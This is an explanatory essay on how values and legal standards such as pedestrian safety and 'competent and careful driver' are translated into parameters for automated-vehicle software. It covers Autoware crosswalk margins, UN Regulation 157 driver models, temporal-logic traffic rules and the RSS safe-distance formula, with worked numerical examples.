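# From stated values to controller settings: how commitments survive or are lost in automated driving

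## What it means to translate a value into a number

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. A value commitment is a general statement, in ordinary language, of what these vehicles should protect or promote, such as safety, fairness or respect for traffic law. Such statements come from the companies that build the vehicles, the regulators that oversee them and the ethicists who write about them. The software that steers and brakes works on numbers. A controller parameter is a number in that software that changes what the vehicle does, such as the seconds to leave between the car and a pedestrian, or the penalty for a sharp turn of the wheel. People make several choices when they turn a commitment into a parameter, and the commitment can lose part of its meaning at any of them.

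### One commitment, followed down

The values hierarchy, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed in *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), is a tool for laying out commitments such as stopping for people at crossings. It has three levels. Values are at the top and are the most general descriptions of what is good or desirable. Norms are in the middle and spell out what respecting a value means in a particular context. Design requirements are at the bottom and are specific enough for engineers to build to. Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards, as van de Poel explains in *Design for values* (2024), by starting from an existing requirement and asking why anybody wanted it.

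At the crossing, the value is the safety of people on foot. A norm that serves it might be that the vehicle gives way to anyone on the crossing or about to step onto it. To turn this norm into a rule, meaning a statement precise enough to check against recorded behaviour, somebody has to decide where the vehicle stops and for how long. Autoware, an open-source package of driving software, documents such a rule on its *category crosswalk* page. When pedestrians or cyclists are on the crossing, the vehicle stops before the stop line and moves off once they have cleared the area.

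The vehicle has to decide while it is still approaching, though, when the person may be on the kerb or halfway over. The crossing module therefore compares two predictions: the time until the vehicle reaches the point where the two paths meet (TTC) and the time until the pedestrian reaches it (TTV). As Autoware documents the logic, the vehicle plans no stop if it will pass early enough,

TTC + m₁ < TTV,

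and none if the pedestrian will be long gone,

TTV + m₂ < TTC.

Otherwise the module inserts a stop point into the vehicle's path. The margins m₁ and m₂ are controller parameters, for which the documentation gives example values of 4 seconds and 13 seconds. In the example for an earlier version, Autoware's *behavior velocity crosswalk module*, the logic is the same but the margins grow with distance. The margin m₁ is zero when the vehicle is 3 seconds away and 1 second when it is 5 seconds away.

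Suppose the vehicle is 3 seconds from the meeting point and a pedestrian is 6 seconds from it. With the 4-second margin, 3 + 4 = 7, which exceeds 6, so the vehicle stops. With the zero margin from the earlier illustration, 3 + 0 = 3, which is less than 6, so it drives through ahead of the pedestrian. Both versions have the same purpose and use the same formula, but the choice of margin determines whether the vehicle stops for this pedestrian.

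The formula also departs from the written rule because it can let the vehicle drive on while someone is on the crossing, if that person is predicted to be enough seconds away from the vehicle's path. A proposed change to the Autoware code would add a switch that keeps the vehicle stopped until pedestrians have left the crossing, but the switch would be off by default. With it off, the software does not guarantee the stop that someone reading only the rule would expect. This is why observed behaviour is a separate level, below the parameters.

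None of these steps is a deduction. The safety of pedestrians does not entail 4 seconds, even given all the facts about braking distances and walking speeds. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), following van de Poel, make the general point that the same norm may be an insufficient or irrelevant reading of a value in another context, and that people who share the value may reject the decomposition. Each lower level is linked to a higher one by a reason, and Aizenberg and van den Hoven distinguish several kinds. A lower element may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, or something that only enables it or removes an obstacle to it. The time margin is a means to not hitting people, while the outline of the crossing in the vehicle's digital map enables the module that protects them. In his lecture slides, also titled *Design for values*,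 van de Poel tests the adequacy of the whole chain by asking whether meeting the requirements counts as an instance of respecting the value. Engineers can measure whether the vehicle meets the requirements, but they have to argue whether doing so counts as respecting the value.

### Where the numbers sit

Driving software usually has three parts. A perception system turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. A planner chooses a path and a speed for the next few seconds. A controller, in the narrow sense, converts that plan into steering, throttle and braking, and corrects the errors it measures as the vehicle moves. Engineers also call the whole decision-making system a "controller", and a "controller parameter" can be a number in any of its parts.

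The resulting mapping from situations to actions is the policy. Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, computed one for a crossing that the vehicle cannot fully see. They started with the values of safety, legality and mobility. They then modelled the approach as a decision problem in which the vehicle has only a probability that someone is crossing, and calculated the acceleration to choose for each probability. They used the policy to drive an experimental vehicle on a closed course. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, took the translation through two iterations.

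Three kinds of parameter matter most. A safety margin is a distance or time that the vehicle keeps in reserve to avoid a collision, like the 4 seconds above. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model that Mobileye researchers published in 2017, gives a formula for such margins. A threshold is a value at which the software switches from one behaviour to another. For example, Autoware's crossing module counts a road user as stopped below a set speed. A reward coefficient is the weight of one aim in the score that a planner or learning system maximises, and a cost weight is the same with the sign reversed.

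Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a small example of cost weights at work. The planner picks the steering commands that minimise

J = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the desired path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle).

Raising C₂ makes the car steer more gently and drift a little from its line, while lowering it makes the car hold the line with sharper movements. Multiplying both weights by ten changes nothing, because the same commands still give the lowest total. Only the ratio between the weights affects behaviour, so one weight can't be interpreted without knowing the other.

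An aim can also enter the software as a constraint, a limit that the planner may not break for the sake of another aim while any permitted action remains. Some systems add a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety rule. A learned policy may have no margin or threshold to read, in which case the last numbers a person chose are the ones that shaped its training. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, warn that a system that learns can come to behave as if it followed a rule nobody encoded, and so "disembody" values that its designers had built in.

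### Faithful translation and how it fails

A translation is faithful if the parameters rank and permit behaviours as the commitment does, across the situations the commitment covers. The test is how the vehicle behaves, so having a parameter with "safety" in its name does not show that the translation is faithful. A vehicle that stops for adults at noon but not for a wheelchair user at dusk has not kept a commitment to people at crossings, even if it performs well on average.

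Translations fail in four ways, which call for different repairs.

A value is omitted when no parameter represents it. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) describe cyclists who feel intimidated by automated vehicles that pass close to them. The passes are legal and the vehicle's beliefs about safe distance may be correct, but nothing in the software represents discomfort, or the splash water and noise that contribute to it. If the vehicle logs only distance and speed, its engineers may be unable to explain a cyclist's complaint. Rakow and colleagues suggest better perception, a ban on close overtaking, or a weaker travel-time goal with more room for the cyclist. The ban would protect the cyclist even if the software never represented discomfort.

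Substitution replaces the value with a measurable proxy. Gerdes and Thornton deliberately replace "harm", which a vehicle cannot estimate confidently from its sensors, with "collision", which it can try to avoid once it has sorted objects into pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and other things. The two usually go together, but a car that swerves clear of an accident can leave two other vehicles unable to avoid each other, so people may be hurt even though the first car has not collided with anything. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge this and suggest communication between vehicles and a suitable choice of constraints as remedies. They also accept that ranking collisions by type may protect a pedestrian from a minor injury while causing major property damage, and think society might accept that for the sake of clarity. A proxy is defensible when the people who choose it say where it diverges from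 the value. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) contains a similar admission that the engineering trade-off between accuracy and speed helps in reasoning about safety and efficiency but does not map cleanly onto them.

A value can also be present in the software but be outweighed because its exchange rate with another value is wrong. Gerdes and Thornton imagine a car that gives heavy weight to protecting its occupants. Hitting a pedestrian generally injures the occupants less than hitting another vehicle, so the car may hit the pedestrian instead. In an invented example, hitting a pedestrian does 0.1 units of harm to the occupant and 5 to the pedestrian, while hitting a parked, empty car does 1 unit of harm to the occupant. With equal weights, the costs are 5.1 and 1, so the planner chooses to hit the parked car. If harm to the occupant is weighted ten times as heavily as harm to the pedestrian, the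 costs become 6 and 10, so the planner chooses to hit the pedestrian. The choice flips at a ratio of about 5.6. The list of aims would not reveal this change, because pedestrian safety is on it in both cases. Gerdes and Thornton also note that engineers cannot always solve the problem by making one weight enormous, because costs of very different magnitude can make the optimisation produce rapidly changing commands or extreme actions.

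The fourth failure is wrong scope, where a number is right in one setting and wrong in another. A planner that treats the lane boundary as an absolute limit behaves well on an open road. But when an obstacle blocks the lane in Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, the same limit leaves the car stuck behind it, and together they block the traffic behind. A lower penalty for crossing the line solves the problem where overtaking is legal and the view is clear, but creates a new one on a blind bend. Engineers can address scope by setting different numbers for different places. Autoware lets map-makers give an individual crossing its own maximum speed and set how far ahead of the crossing that speed begins to apply. If they enter a speed but no distance, the software uses 2.0 metres on every road.

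### Several right answers

A commitment can fail in these ways only if it is definite enough, and often it is only partly definite. Van de Poel distinguishes conceptualising a value, which clarifies what it means in general, from specifying it, which turns it into norms and requirements for one context. He gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, but if it means control, the app needs an interface through which users decide who sees what. In *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) likewise argue that designers often overlook how different conceptions of a value produce different requirements.

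The safety of a person at a crossing can also be understood in different ways. It may mean that no car touches them, in which case a short margin is enough if the predictions are good, or that they can cross without fear, in which case a car that passes ahead of them has failed even if it was never close. Choosing one of these meanings still does not determine the number. "Stop for people at crossings" rules out a margin of zero combined with poor predictions, but it gives no basis for choosing between 4 seconds and 4.5. It does not determine the form of the rule either. An older Autoware document, *crosswalk design*, has the vehicle slow to 10 km/h whenever a relevant road user is in a marked area near the crossing. Several translations can therefore be equally faithful to the commitment, and choosing among them requires other grounds, such as law, comfort or the flow of traffic.

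Designers can use this latitude to resolve some conflicts between values. Two values may conflict only under their current specifications, and one of the four types of strategy van de Poel describes for such conflicts is to look for other adequate specifications that are compatible. In his slides, he warns that respecifying may relax a value unacceptably. A company that shortens a margin because its cars hold up traffic can describe the change as an adequate respecification or as an unacceptable relaxation, and an outsider can judge the description only if there is a record of what the margin was for.

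### Writing the steps down

Some researchers have tried to build that record into the design process. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) write values down as goals alongside the functional ones and turn them into requirements that software can check for conflicts. Their case study is a network of medical body sensors. For traffic, Rakow and colleagues propose the value-aligned operational design domain. An ordinary operational design domain lists the conditions, such as road type and weather, in which an automated system may operate. The value-aligned version adds a ranking of goals that the vehicle may sacrifice on its own. It also sets conditions for entering and leaving that arrangement and names the party who takes over when the vehicle leaves it.

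Their worked example is a highway journey. The vehicle may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow, which the ranking treats as incomparable. It may enter the domain only if it does not plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds. The driver has accepted a 20 per cent increase in travel time, and if the vehicle predicts with 85 per cent confidence that the increase will be larger, it asks the driver for input. If it predicts with 70 per cent confidence that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

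Such a record would show an outsider that the 20 per cent came from the driver and the confidence levels from the designers, which a bare parameter file would not. It does not include a reason for choosing 85 rather than 95, and because the three goals are unranked, it leaves the hardest part of the translation to the vehicle. Rakow and colleagues, who present a design but no vehicle trial, acknowledge that what it takes to enact a priority remains unsettled. One approximation they offer is a pattern over time, for instance that environmental concerns come before driving efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. Anyone with the logs could check that, but a vehicle could also satisfy it by favouring the environment only on stretches where doing so does not reduce driving efficiency. The example also applies only in "normal traffic", a phrase that the proposal leaves to be formally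 defined.

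## Turning legal language into rules a machine can check

Traffic law relies on phrases that people apply by judgement. In Britain, for example, a person drives carelessly if they fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that test without deciding exactly how quickly such a driver reacts, but regulators who want to hold driving software to the same standard in a simulation have to pick a specific reaction time.

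### A careful driver in numbers

The best-documented attempt is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and brake on motorways and similar roads without further input from the driver. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h.

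The regulation turns its legal terms into numbers in stages. The system must be free of "unreasonable risks", which an annex defines as risks higher than those of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. The system must also cause no collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a simulated competent and careful driver would have avoided it, so the strictness of the whole standard depends on how that simulated driver behaves.

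For one situation, the cut-in, the regulation also gives a direct formula. A slower car moves into the lane ahead, and the vehicle must avoid hitting it if

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

Time to collision here is the number of seconds until the two vehicles touch if neither changes speed. It is measured when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and the car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². If the automated vehicle is doing 60 km/h and the other car 10 km/h, the gap closes at 13.9 metres per second. The threshold is then 13.9/12 + 0.35, or about 1.5 seconds, which is a gap of 21 metres. If the gap is 20 metres, this clause does not require the automated vehicle to avoid the crash.

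A separate annex offers two driver models as guidance on which collisions are preventable. In the first, the careful-driver model, a "competent and careful" driver notices a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.59 m/s². In the same example, the gap shrinks by 16 metres during the two delays and by about 17 during braking, so this driver needs a gap of 33 metres when the other car begins to stray. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 21 metres, because the gap shrinks while the other car drifts towards the line.

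Even these numbers can be read in different ways. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) describes the model as braking after a delay of 0.6 seconds once the time to collision is below 2 seconds, whereas in the regulation 0.6 seconds is the time it takes to reach full braking. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) describes the risk evaluation as a fixed sideways distance of 0.72 metres. The other car covers that distance in 0.4 seconds only if it drifts at 1.8 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second it takes 1.44 seconds, so the simulated driver reacts about a second later.

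The second model, the fuzzy safety model, first checks whether the other car is likely to drift across before the vehicle has passed it. If so, it rates the danger on a scale from 0 to 1 and brakes in proportion. With the regulation's values and the same starting speeds, it brakes gently when the gap is below about 51 metres, at 4 m/s² when the gap is 37 metres, and at its maximum of 6 m/s² below about 26 metres. Its reaction time is 0.75 seconds.

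### Which collisions count as avoidable

If the chosen driver model avoids a collision, the vehicle is expected to avoid it too. Mattas and colleagues used drone recordings of German motorways to test what difference the choice of model makes. They compared the regulation's formula, its two driver models, and a driver that follows RSS, Mobileye's formal safety model. They took the 99 most severe cut-ins, none of which ended in a crash, and replaced the driver behind with each model in turn. They also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in adjacent lanes, where braking for the neighbour was unnecessary.

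De Gelder and Op den Camp used the same recordings for a harsher test. They re-ran each situation ten times with starting gaps between 2 and 0.2 seconds, so that some crashes were bound to happen. The first two columns of results below are from Mattas and colleagues, and the last two are from de Gelder and Op den Camp.

| Model | Cut-ins judged unavoidable (of 99) | Needless braking for a neighbour (of 243,897) | Crashes in cut-ins (of 3,620) | Crashes when the car ahead braked (of 4,820) |
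|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | 14 | 0 | 349 | 2,202 |
| Careful-driver model | 9 | 3 | 538 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 | 266 | 6 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 0 | 15,782 | 387 | 15 |

Every entry in the first column is an error, since a real driver avoided each of those crashes. In the cases that the formula and the careful-driver model got wrong, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². They had seen the cut-in coming and eased off early, which neither of those models can do. The fuzzy model can react early, but it also braked for about 6 per cent of the neighbouring vehicles that stayed in their lanes. RSS braked needlessly far less often but much harder. Mattas and colleagues designed the fuzzy model themselves, and they ran it with comfortable braking set at 3 m/s² instead of the regulation's 4 m/s².

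The models rank differently depending on the test. The formula misjudged more of the 99 real cut-ins than the careful-driver model did, but it crashed less often in the harsher test, where it also did better than the fuzzy model. Its 2,202 crashes behind a braking car are a poor guide to its quality, because the regulation applies it only to cut-ins. The careful-driver model's 1,303 crashes in that column are partly due to the very short starting gaps. When Mattas and colleagues started it 2 seconds behind the car ahead, it avoided every such crash.

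Drone recordings of ordinary traffic contain few emergencies. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) therefore used 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and radar. It replaced each driver's evasive braking with the models' responses. Without any response, 24 of the 38 near-crashes would have ended in a crash.

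The careful-driver model braked in 34 of the 38 events. In 27 of these it braked later than the human, and in three it crashed. In all three crashes the other car was moving sideways quickly, and the model has a fixed delay regardless of urgency. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 events, by more than 2 seconds in five of them. It also braked once for a car two lanes away.

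Two-thirds of the human drivers in this comparison were under 35, and they were not selected for being careful. Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to average drivers, or slightly worse ones, than to competent and careful ones. A careful driver should have done better than these volunteers, which makes the late braking a more serious failing. However, the sample is small and excludes drivers who were distracted or who steered to avoid the hazard.

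The two models are wrong in opposite directions. A benchmark that reacts too late allows crashes that ordinary people avoid. One that reacts too early can set a standard no person meets, because it may already have slowed down for a harmless wobble when the real cut-in begins. The regulation presents both as competent and careful drivers but, as Olleja and colleagues point out, gives no source or rationale for the values in the first model.

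The description of the traffic situation also matters. Regulators simplify a cut-in to a few numbers, such as two constant speeds and a rate of sideways drift. De Gelder and Op den Camp compared simplified situations with recorded ones and found that the simplified version of a braking car, modelled on the regulation's, missed many of the failures that the recorded movements produced. They recommend that the regulation require a justification for the simplification too.

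### Writing one rule in temporal logic

A driver model deals only with collisions, but most traffic rules apply whether or not a crash is near. Researchers often write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold over time. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) illustrates the first two with "always stay in lane" and "eventually turn left". "Until" can express a rule that the indicator stays on until the lane change is complete.

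In 2017, Albert Rizaldi and colleagues showed how to formalize a traffic rule in two steps with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They first wrote the rule in abstract terms, then defined each term using positions, speeds and accelerations. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists later work of this kind, including temporal-logic versions of motorway and intersection rules by Maierhofer, Althoff and their colleagues. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll did the same for dual carriageways and tested their rules on a public dataset.

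The lane-keeping rule in Regulation 157 shows what the work involves. Its trigger is that the system is switched on, and its duty is to stay inside the lane:

always (active → inLane)

The arrow means "if the left side holds, the right side must hold". This version is too strict, because the regulation lets a suitably equipped vehicle cross the line for four purposes: to change lanes, to swerve in an emergency, to make way for emergency vehicles, and to get round an obstacle that partly blocks the lane. Adding these exceptions gives

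always (active → inLane ∨ laneChange ∨ swerve ∨ makeWay ∨ passing)

where ∨ means "or". Each word now needs a definition. For "passing", the regulation requires that an ordinary lane change is impossible and that the manoeuvre does not increase the risk to anyone:

passing = partlyBlocked ∧ noLaneChange ∧ noAddedRisk

where ∧ means "and". The vehicle must also aim to return to its lane once it is past the obstacle. "Eventually inLane" is too weak for this, because a car that stayed over the line for ten kilometres could still comply by returning later. The rule needs a time limit, T seconds, which the regulation does not give:

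always (pastObstacle ∧ not inLane → inLane within T)

The two rules now conflict, which a lawyer reading the original sentence would probably miss. As soon as the car has passed the obstacle, "partlyBlocked" becomes false and the exception ends, but the wheels are still over the line. The main rule counts this as a breach, while the last rule allows T seconds to get back. Extending the exception until T seconds after the car has passed the obstacle resolves the conflict, and the main rule then enforces the return by itself.

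Software can check a rule like this on a recording or while the vehicle is moving. In *Nature Communications* in 2024, Yu and colleagues described a monitor that runs while the vehicle is moving and uses triggers to decide which rules to check. Where the law leaves a threshold vague, they derive it from recorded human driving. This supplies the missing T, but it also makes common practice, including any bad habits most drivers share, the standard for what counts as lawful.

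### From obeyed or broken to a score

A verdict of "obeyed" or "broken" does not help a planner choose between two lawful paths, and it gives a learning system no hint of how to improve. Researchers therefore compute a robustness value, which measures how far the vehicle is from breaking the rule. The value is positive if the vehicle obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. For a speed limit of 30 metres per second it is 30 − speed, and for a minimum gap of 2 metres it is distance − 2. When both rules apply, the combined value is the smaller of the two:

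min(30 − speed, distance − 2)

The first term is in metres per second and the second in metres, so the minimum compares quantities with no common scale. Suppose the planner can drive at 29 metres per second with a gap of 8 metres, or at 25 with a gap of 4. The faster option scores min(1, 6) = 1 and the slower one min(5, 2) = 2, so the planner slows down and accepts the smaller gap. If an engineer enters speeds in kilometres per hour instead, the limit becomes 108 and the two speeds 104.4 and 90. The faster option then scores min(3.6, 6) = 3.6 and the slower one min(18, 2) = 2, so the planner picks the faster option.

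The change of units has altered how speed is weighed against distance. A margin of 1 metre per second now counts as much as 3.6 metres of gap instead of 1 metre, although nothing on the road has changed and both options are lawful in either set of units. No one deliberately made this judgement about which danger matters more.

Qian and Mitsch warn about this mixing of units in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*. They derive part of a learning system's reward from a verified safety model of a vehicle, and the raw score combines acceleration, speed and position. They rescale the score, as a whole or term by term, with functions that never change its sign, so an engineer can give one aim more weight than another without making a breach count as compliance. They also propose a version in which the safety score affects the reward only when the vehicle breaks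 the rule, since rewarding ever larger margins could make the vehicle overcautious.

Rescaling makes the judgement visible, but someone still has to make it, and the scaling function can make the result depend on the choice of units again. One of Qian and Mitsch's examples cubes negative scores to punish violations more strongly. A shortfall of 2 metres becomes −8, as intended, but a shortfall of half a metre becomes −0.125, a milder penalty than the original −0.5. Measured in centimetres, the same half-metre shortfall would become −125,000.

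Dividing each term by a reference value removes the units, but the choice of reference value can also change the result. If the engineer divides the speed term by 30 and the distance term by the 2-metre minimum, the slower option in the example wins. If the engineer instead divides the distance term by a sensor range of 100 metres, the faster option wins. Rulebooks, which rank rules by priority, can avoid using a common scale.

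### What the formulas leave out

Translating "reasonable" into a number preserves only part of its meaning. Under the United Nations regulation, a vehicle may not start a lane change that forces someone approaching from behind to "unreasonably decelerate". The limit is 3.0 m/s² in an ordinary lane change and 3.7 m/s² when the system is bringing the car to a safe stop because the driver has not taken over. The drafters evidently thought that what is reasonable depends on the reason for the manoeuvre, and they allowed for one such reason. A court could also consider whether the road was wet or whether the person behind was on a motorcycle, but the limit of 3.0 m/s² is the same in those cases.

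Elsewhere the drafters kept general wording, such as the requirement that the vehicle leave "sufficient" distance when it passes an obstacle. The manufacturer has to demonstrate to a testing body how the vehicle does this, so people can still exercise judgement. A programmer who writes the same rule in temporal logic has to replace "sufficient" with a number, and someone who later reads the checker's verdict may not know that the programmer chose that number.

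Conflicts between rules are harder to see in a formula than in a statute. The regulation settles some of them explicitly. For example, when a car cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the vehicle must restore the gap without braking harshly, except in an emergency. If the drafters have not foreseen a conflict, a logical "and" of the two rules is false whatever the vehicle does. A planner that maximises robustness will then pick the least negative score, and its choice can depend on the units. If the choice is between exceeding the speed limit by 1 metre per second and leaving a gap of half a metre where 2 metres are required, the scores are −1 and −1.5 with speed in metres per second, so the planner speeds. With speed in kilometres per hour they are −3.6 and −1.5, so it leaves the half-metre gap.

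Exceptions cause trouble because a formula allows only the ones it lists. The regulation's exceptions include crossing a line to get round a stopped truck that blocks only part of the lane, so the vehicle need not get stuck as Gerdes and Thornton's simulated car did behind an obstacle. But suppose a driver has broken down and is standing on the hard shoulder. A considerate motorist might move slightly over the far line to give them room. The lane is not blocked, no collision is imminent and the motorist is not changing lanes, so this breaches the formula. Experts can add another exception, but they will have to keep doing so. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites that labour as a reason to have language models derive the requirements instead.

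### Where the standard stands now

Regulators kept using the phrase "a competent and careful human driver" after the dispute over its numbers. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft that went forward in January required systems to perform at least as well as such a driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The accompanying UN regulation, number 185, covers vehicles from cars to buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

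The new rules require the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Mattas and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which policymakers set the overall level of safety and leave the developer to prove that it has been met, as attractive to policymakers but very hard for a developer to satisfy. A safety case can draw on better evidence than a fixed reaction time, but it is harder for an outsider to check than a formula in an annex.

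Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2025 the government called for evidence on what the statement should contain, and planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Act specifies no reaction time or braking force, so any such numbers must come from the statement or from the tests that regulators use to apply it.

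## Safe following distance as a formula

Tort law requires drivers to take "reasonable care" but, like the British and United Nations standards, gives no figures. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of definitions of that duty, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), that are precise enough to prove theorems about. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company then owned by Intel.

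They proposed RSS partly because test mileage cannot establish whether a car is safe. By their figures, human driving causes about one death per million hours. To show by road testing that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software. RSS instead limits what the car may do, whatever software makes the decisions.

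### Five rules and what they share

RSS starts from five rules that a driving instructor might give: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others have not given you, be careful where your view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

To make these rules checkable, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe distance for each kind of encounter. Two cars are in danger when the gap between them is too short both along the road and across it. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are always too close along the road, so danger begins when one drifts towards the other, and the proper response is to stop the drift. When one car closes in on another in the same lane, the proper response is for the car behind to brake. Under RSS, whoever failed to make the proper response is responsible for any crash.

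Driver-assistance systems have often used time to collision instead. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019) shows why this is a poor measure of safe following. If a car doing 10 metres per second is 3 centimetres behind one doing 9.99, the gap closes at 1 centimetre per second. The time to collision is 3 seconds, so an emergency braking system set to act at 2 seconds does nothing. RSS bases the safe distance on what would happen if the car in front braked hard.

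### The formula, term by term

Under RSS, a following distance is safe if the rear car can stop in time even when the front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, and the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes no harder than a stated minimum.

The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ (rho), the response time of the rear car
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
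- b_min, the least it will brake afterwards
- b_max, the hardest the front car will brake

During the response time the rear car covers v_r ρ metres at its original speed and another ½ a ρ² because it is accelerating. It is then moving at v_r + ρa. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed, so it travels v²/(2b). The rear car therefore needs a further (v_r + ρa)²/(2 b_min). Meanwhile the front car travels v_f²/(2 b_max) before it stops, which leaves the rear car that much more room. Subtracting this gives

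d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)).

The maximum with zero is there because a slow car behind a fast one can produce a negative result.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The table compares a cautious setting with a brisk one.

| Part of the distance (metres) | Cautious: ρ = 1 s, b_min = 4 m/s² | Brisk: ρ = 0.5 s, b_min = 6 m/s² |
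|---|---|---|
| Response time, at the original speed | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Extra from accelerating | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Rear car's braking | 60.5 | 36.75 |
| Front car's braking | −25.0 | −25.0 |
| Safe distance | 56.5 | 22.0 |

The cautious car stays 2.8 seconds behind and the brisk one 1.1 seconds. The two-second rule falls between them and would give 40 metres. Halving the response time alone cuts the cautious car's distance to 40.4 metres, and stronger braking accounts for the rest of the difference. The same proof covers both settings, so a company could use either and truthfully say that its cars keep far enough back to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly, provided the cars perform as the setting assumes.

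Part of the latitude comes from b_min, which sources define differently. In the original definition, it is the least that the rear car will brake. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls it the maximum comfortable braking rate. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, define it as the minimum braking the car is capable of. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* describes it as the minimum reasonable force a human driver would be likely to use in the situation. The last three definitions depend respectively on passengers' comfort, the car's brakes and tyres, and driving habits. The 4 and the 6 in the table could therefore both describe the same car in the same conditions, one as comfortable braking and the other as braking capability.

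The front car's b_max is even harder to set, because the rear car cannot know it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a large value covers more real situations but makes the car drive too cautiously. If b_max is infinite, the car treats every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the cautious setting requires a gap of 81.5 metres. They leave the values to regulators, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another.

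### What the proof guarantees

The formula covers only the final gap, when both cars have stopped, so the proof must also rule out an earlier collision. Hasuo does this by comparing the cars' speeds over time. The gap is smallest at the end if the rear car is faster throughout, at the start if it is slower throughout, and at one of those two moments if it begins slower and becomes faster. The remaining case, in which the rear car begins faster and becomes slower, cannot occur while both cars are moving as long as the front car brakes harder. A gap that is positive at the start and the end is therefore positive throughout.

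That covers a single braking manoeuvre. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to a whole journey by induction. A crash can happen only after the situation has become dangerous. At the moment it becomes dangerous, the gap is still just long enough for the proper response to lead to a safe gap or a standstill without a collision. The same argument applies each time danger arises again.

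According to the theorem, a car that starts at a safe distance and always makes the proper response will never hit the car in front. This holds if the front car does not brake harder than b_max or roll backwards, and the rear car responds within ρ seconds, accelerates no faster than a and brakes at b_min or harder. The sensors must also measure distances and speeds correctly. If a car uses the brisk setting but can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 40.4 metres but has only 22 metres.

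Hasuo's reconstruction explains the logic behind these assumptions. He treats an RSS rule as a condition the car can check now, such as the minimum gap, paired with a response that keeps it safe from then on. Starting the response while the condition holds must never end in a collision. The response must also follow the five rules, so that other drivers can assume the car will behave responsibly, as it assumes they will.

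Some of the assumptions rest on moral judgement. Hasuo notes that a comet hitting the front car and stopping it instantly is physically possible and would break the proof, but he excludes this case because nobody would hold the driver behind responsible. He can prove the first requirement mathematically, but he offers what he calls an informal argument for the second because the five rules are not formal statements. The mathematics therefore links the rule to the parameters, but the step from the value to the rule still depends on persuading people, as it did in van de Poel's hierarchy.

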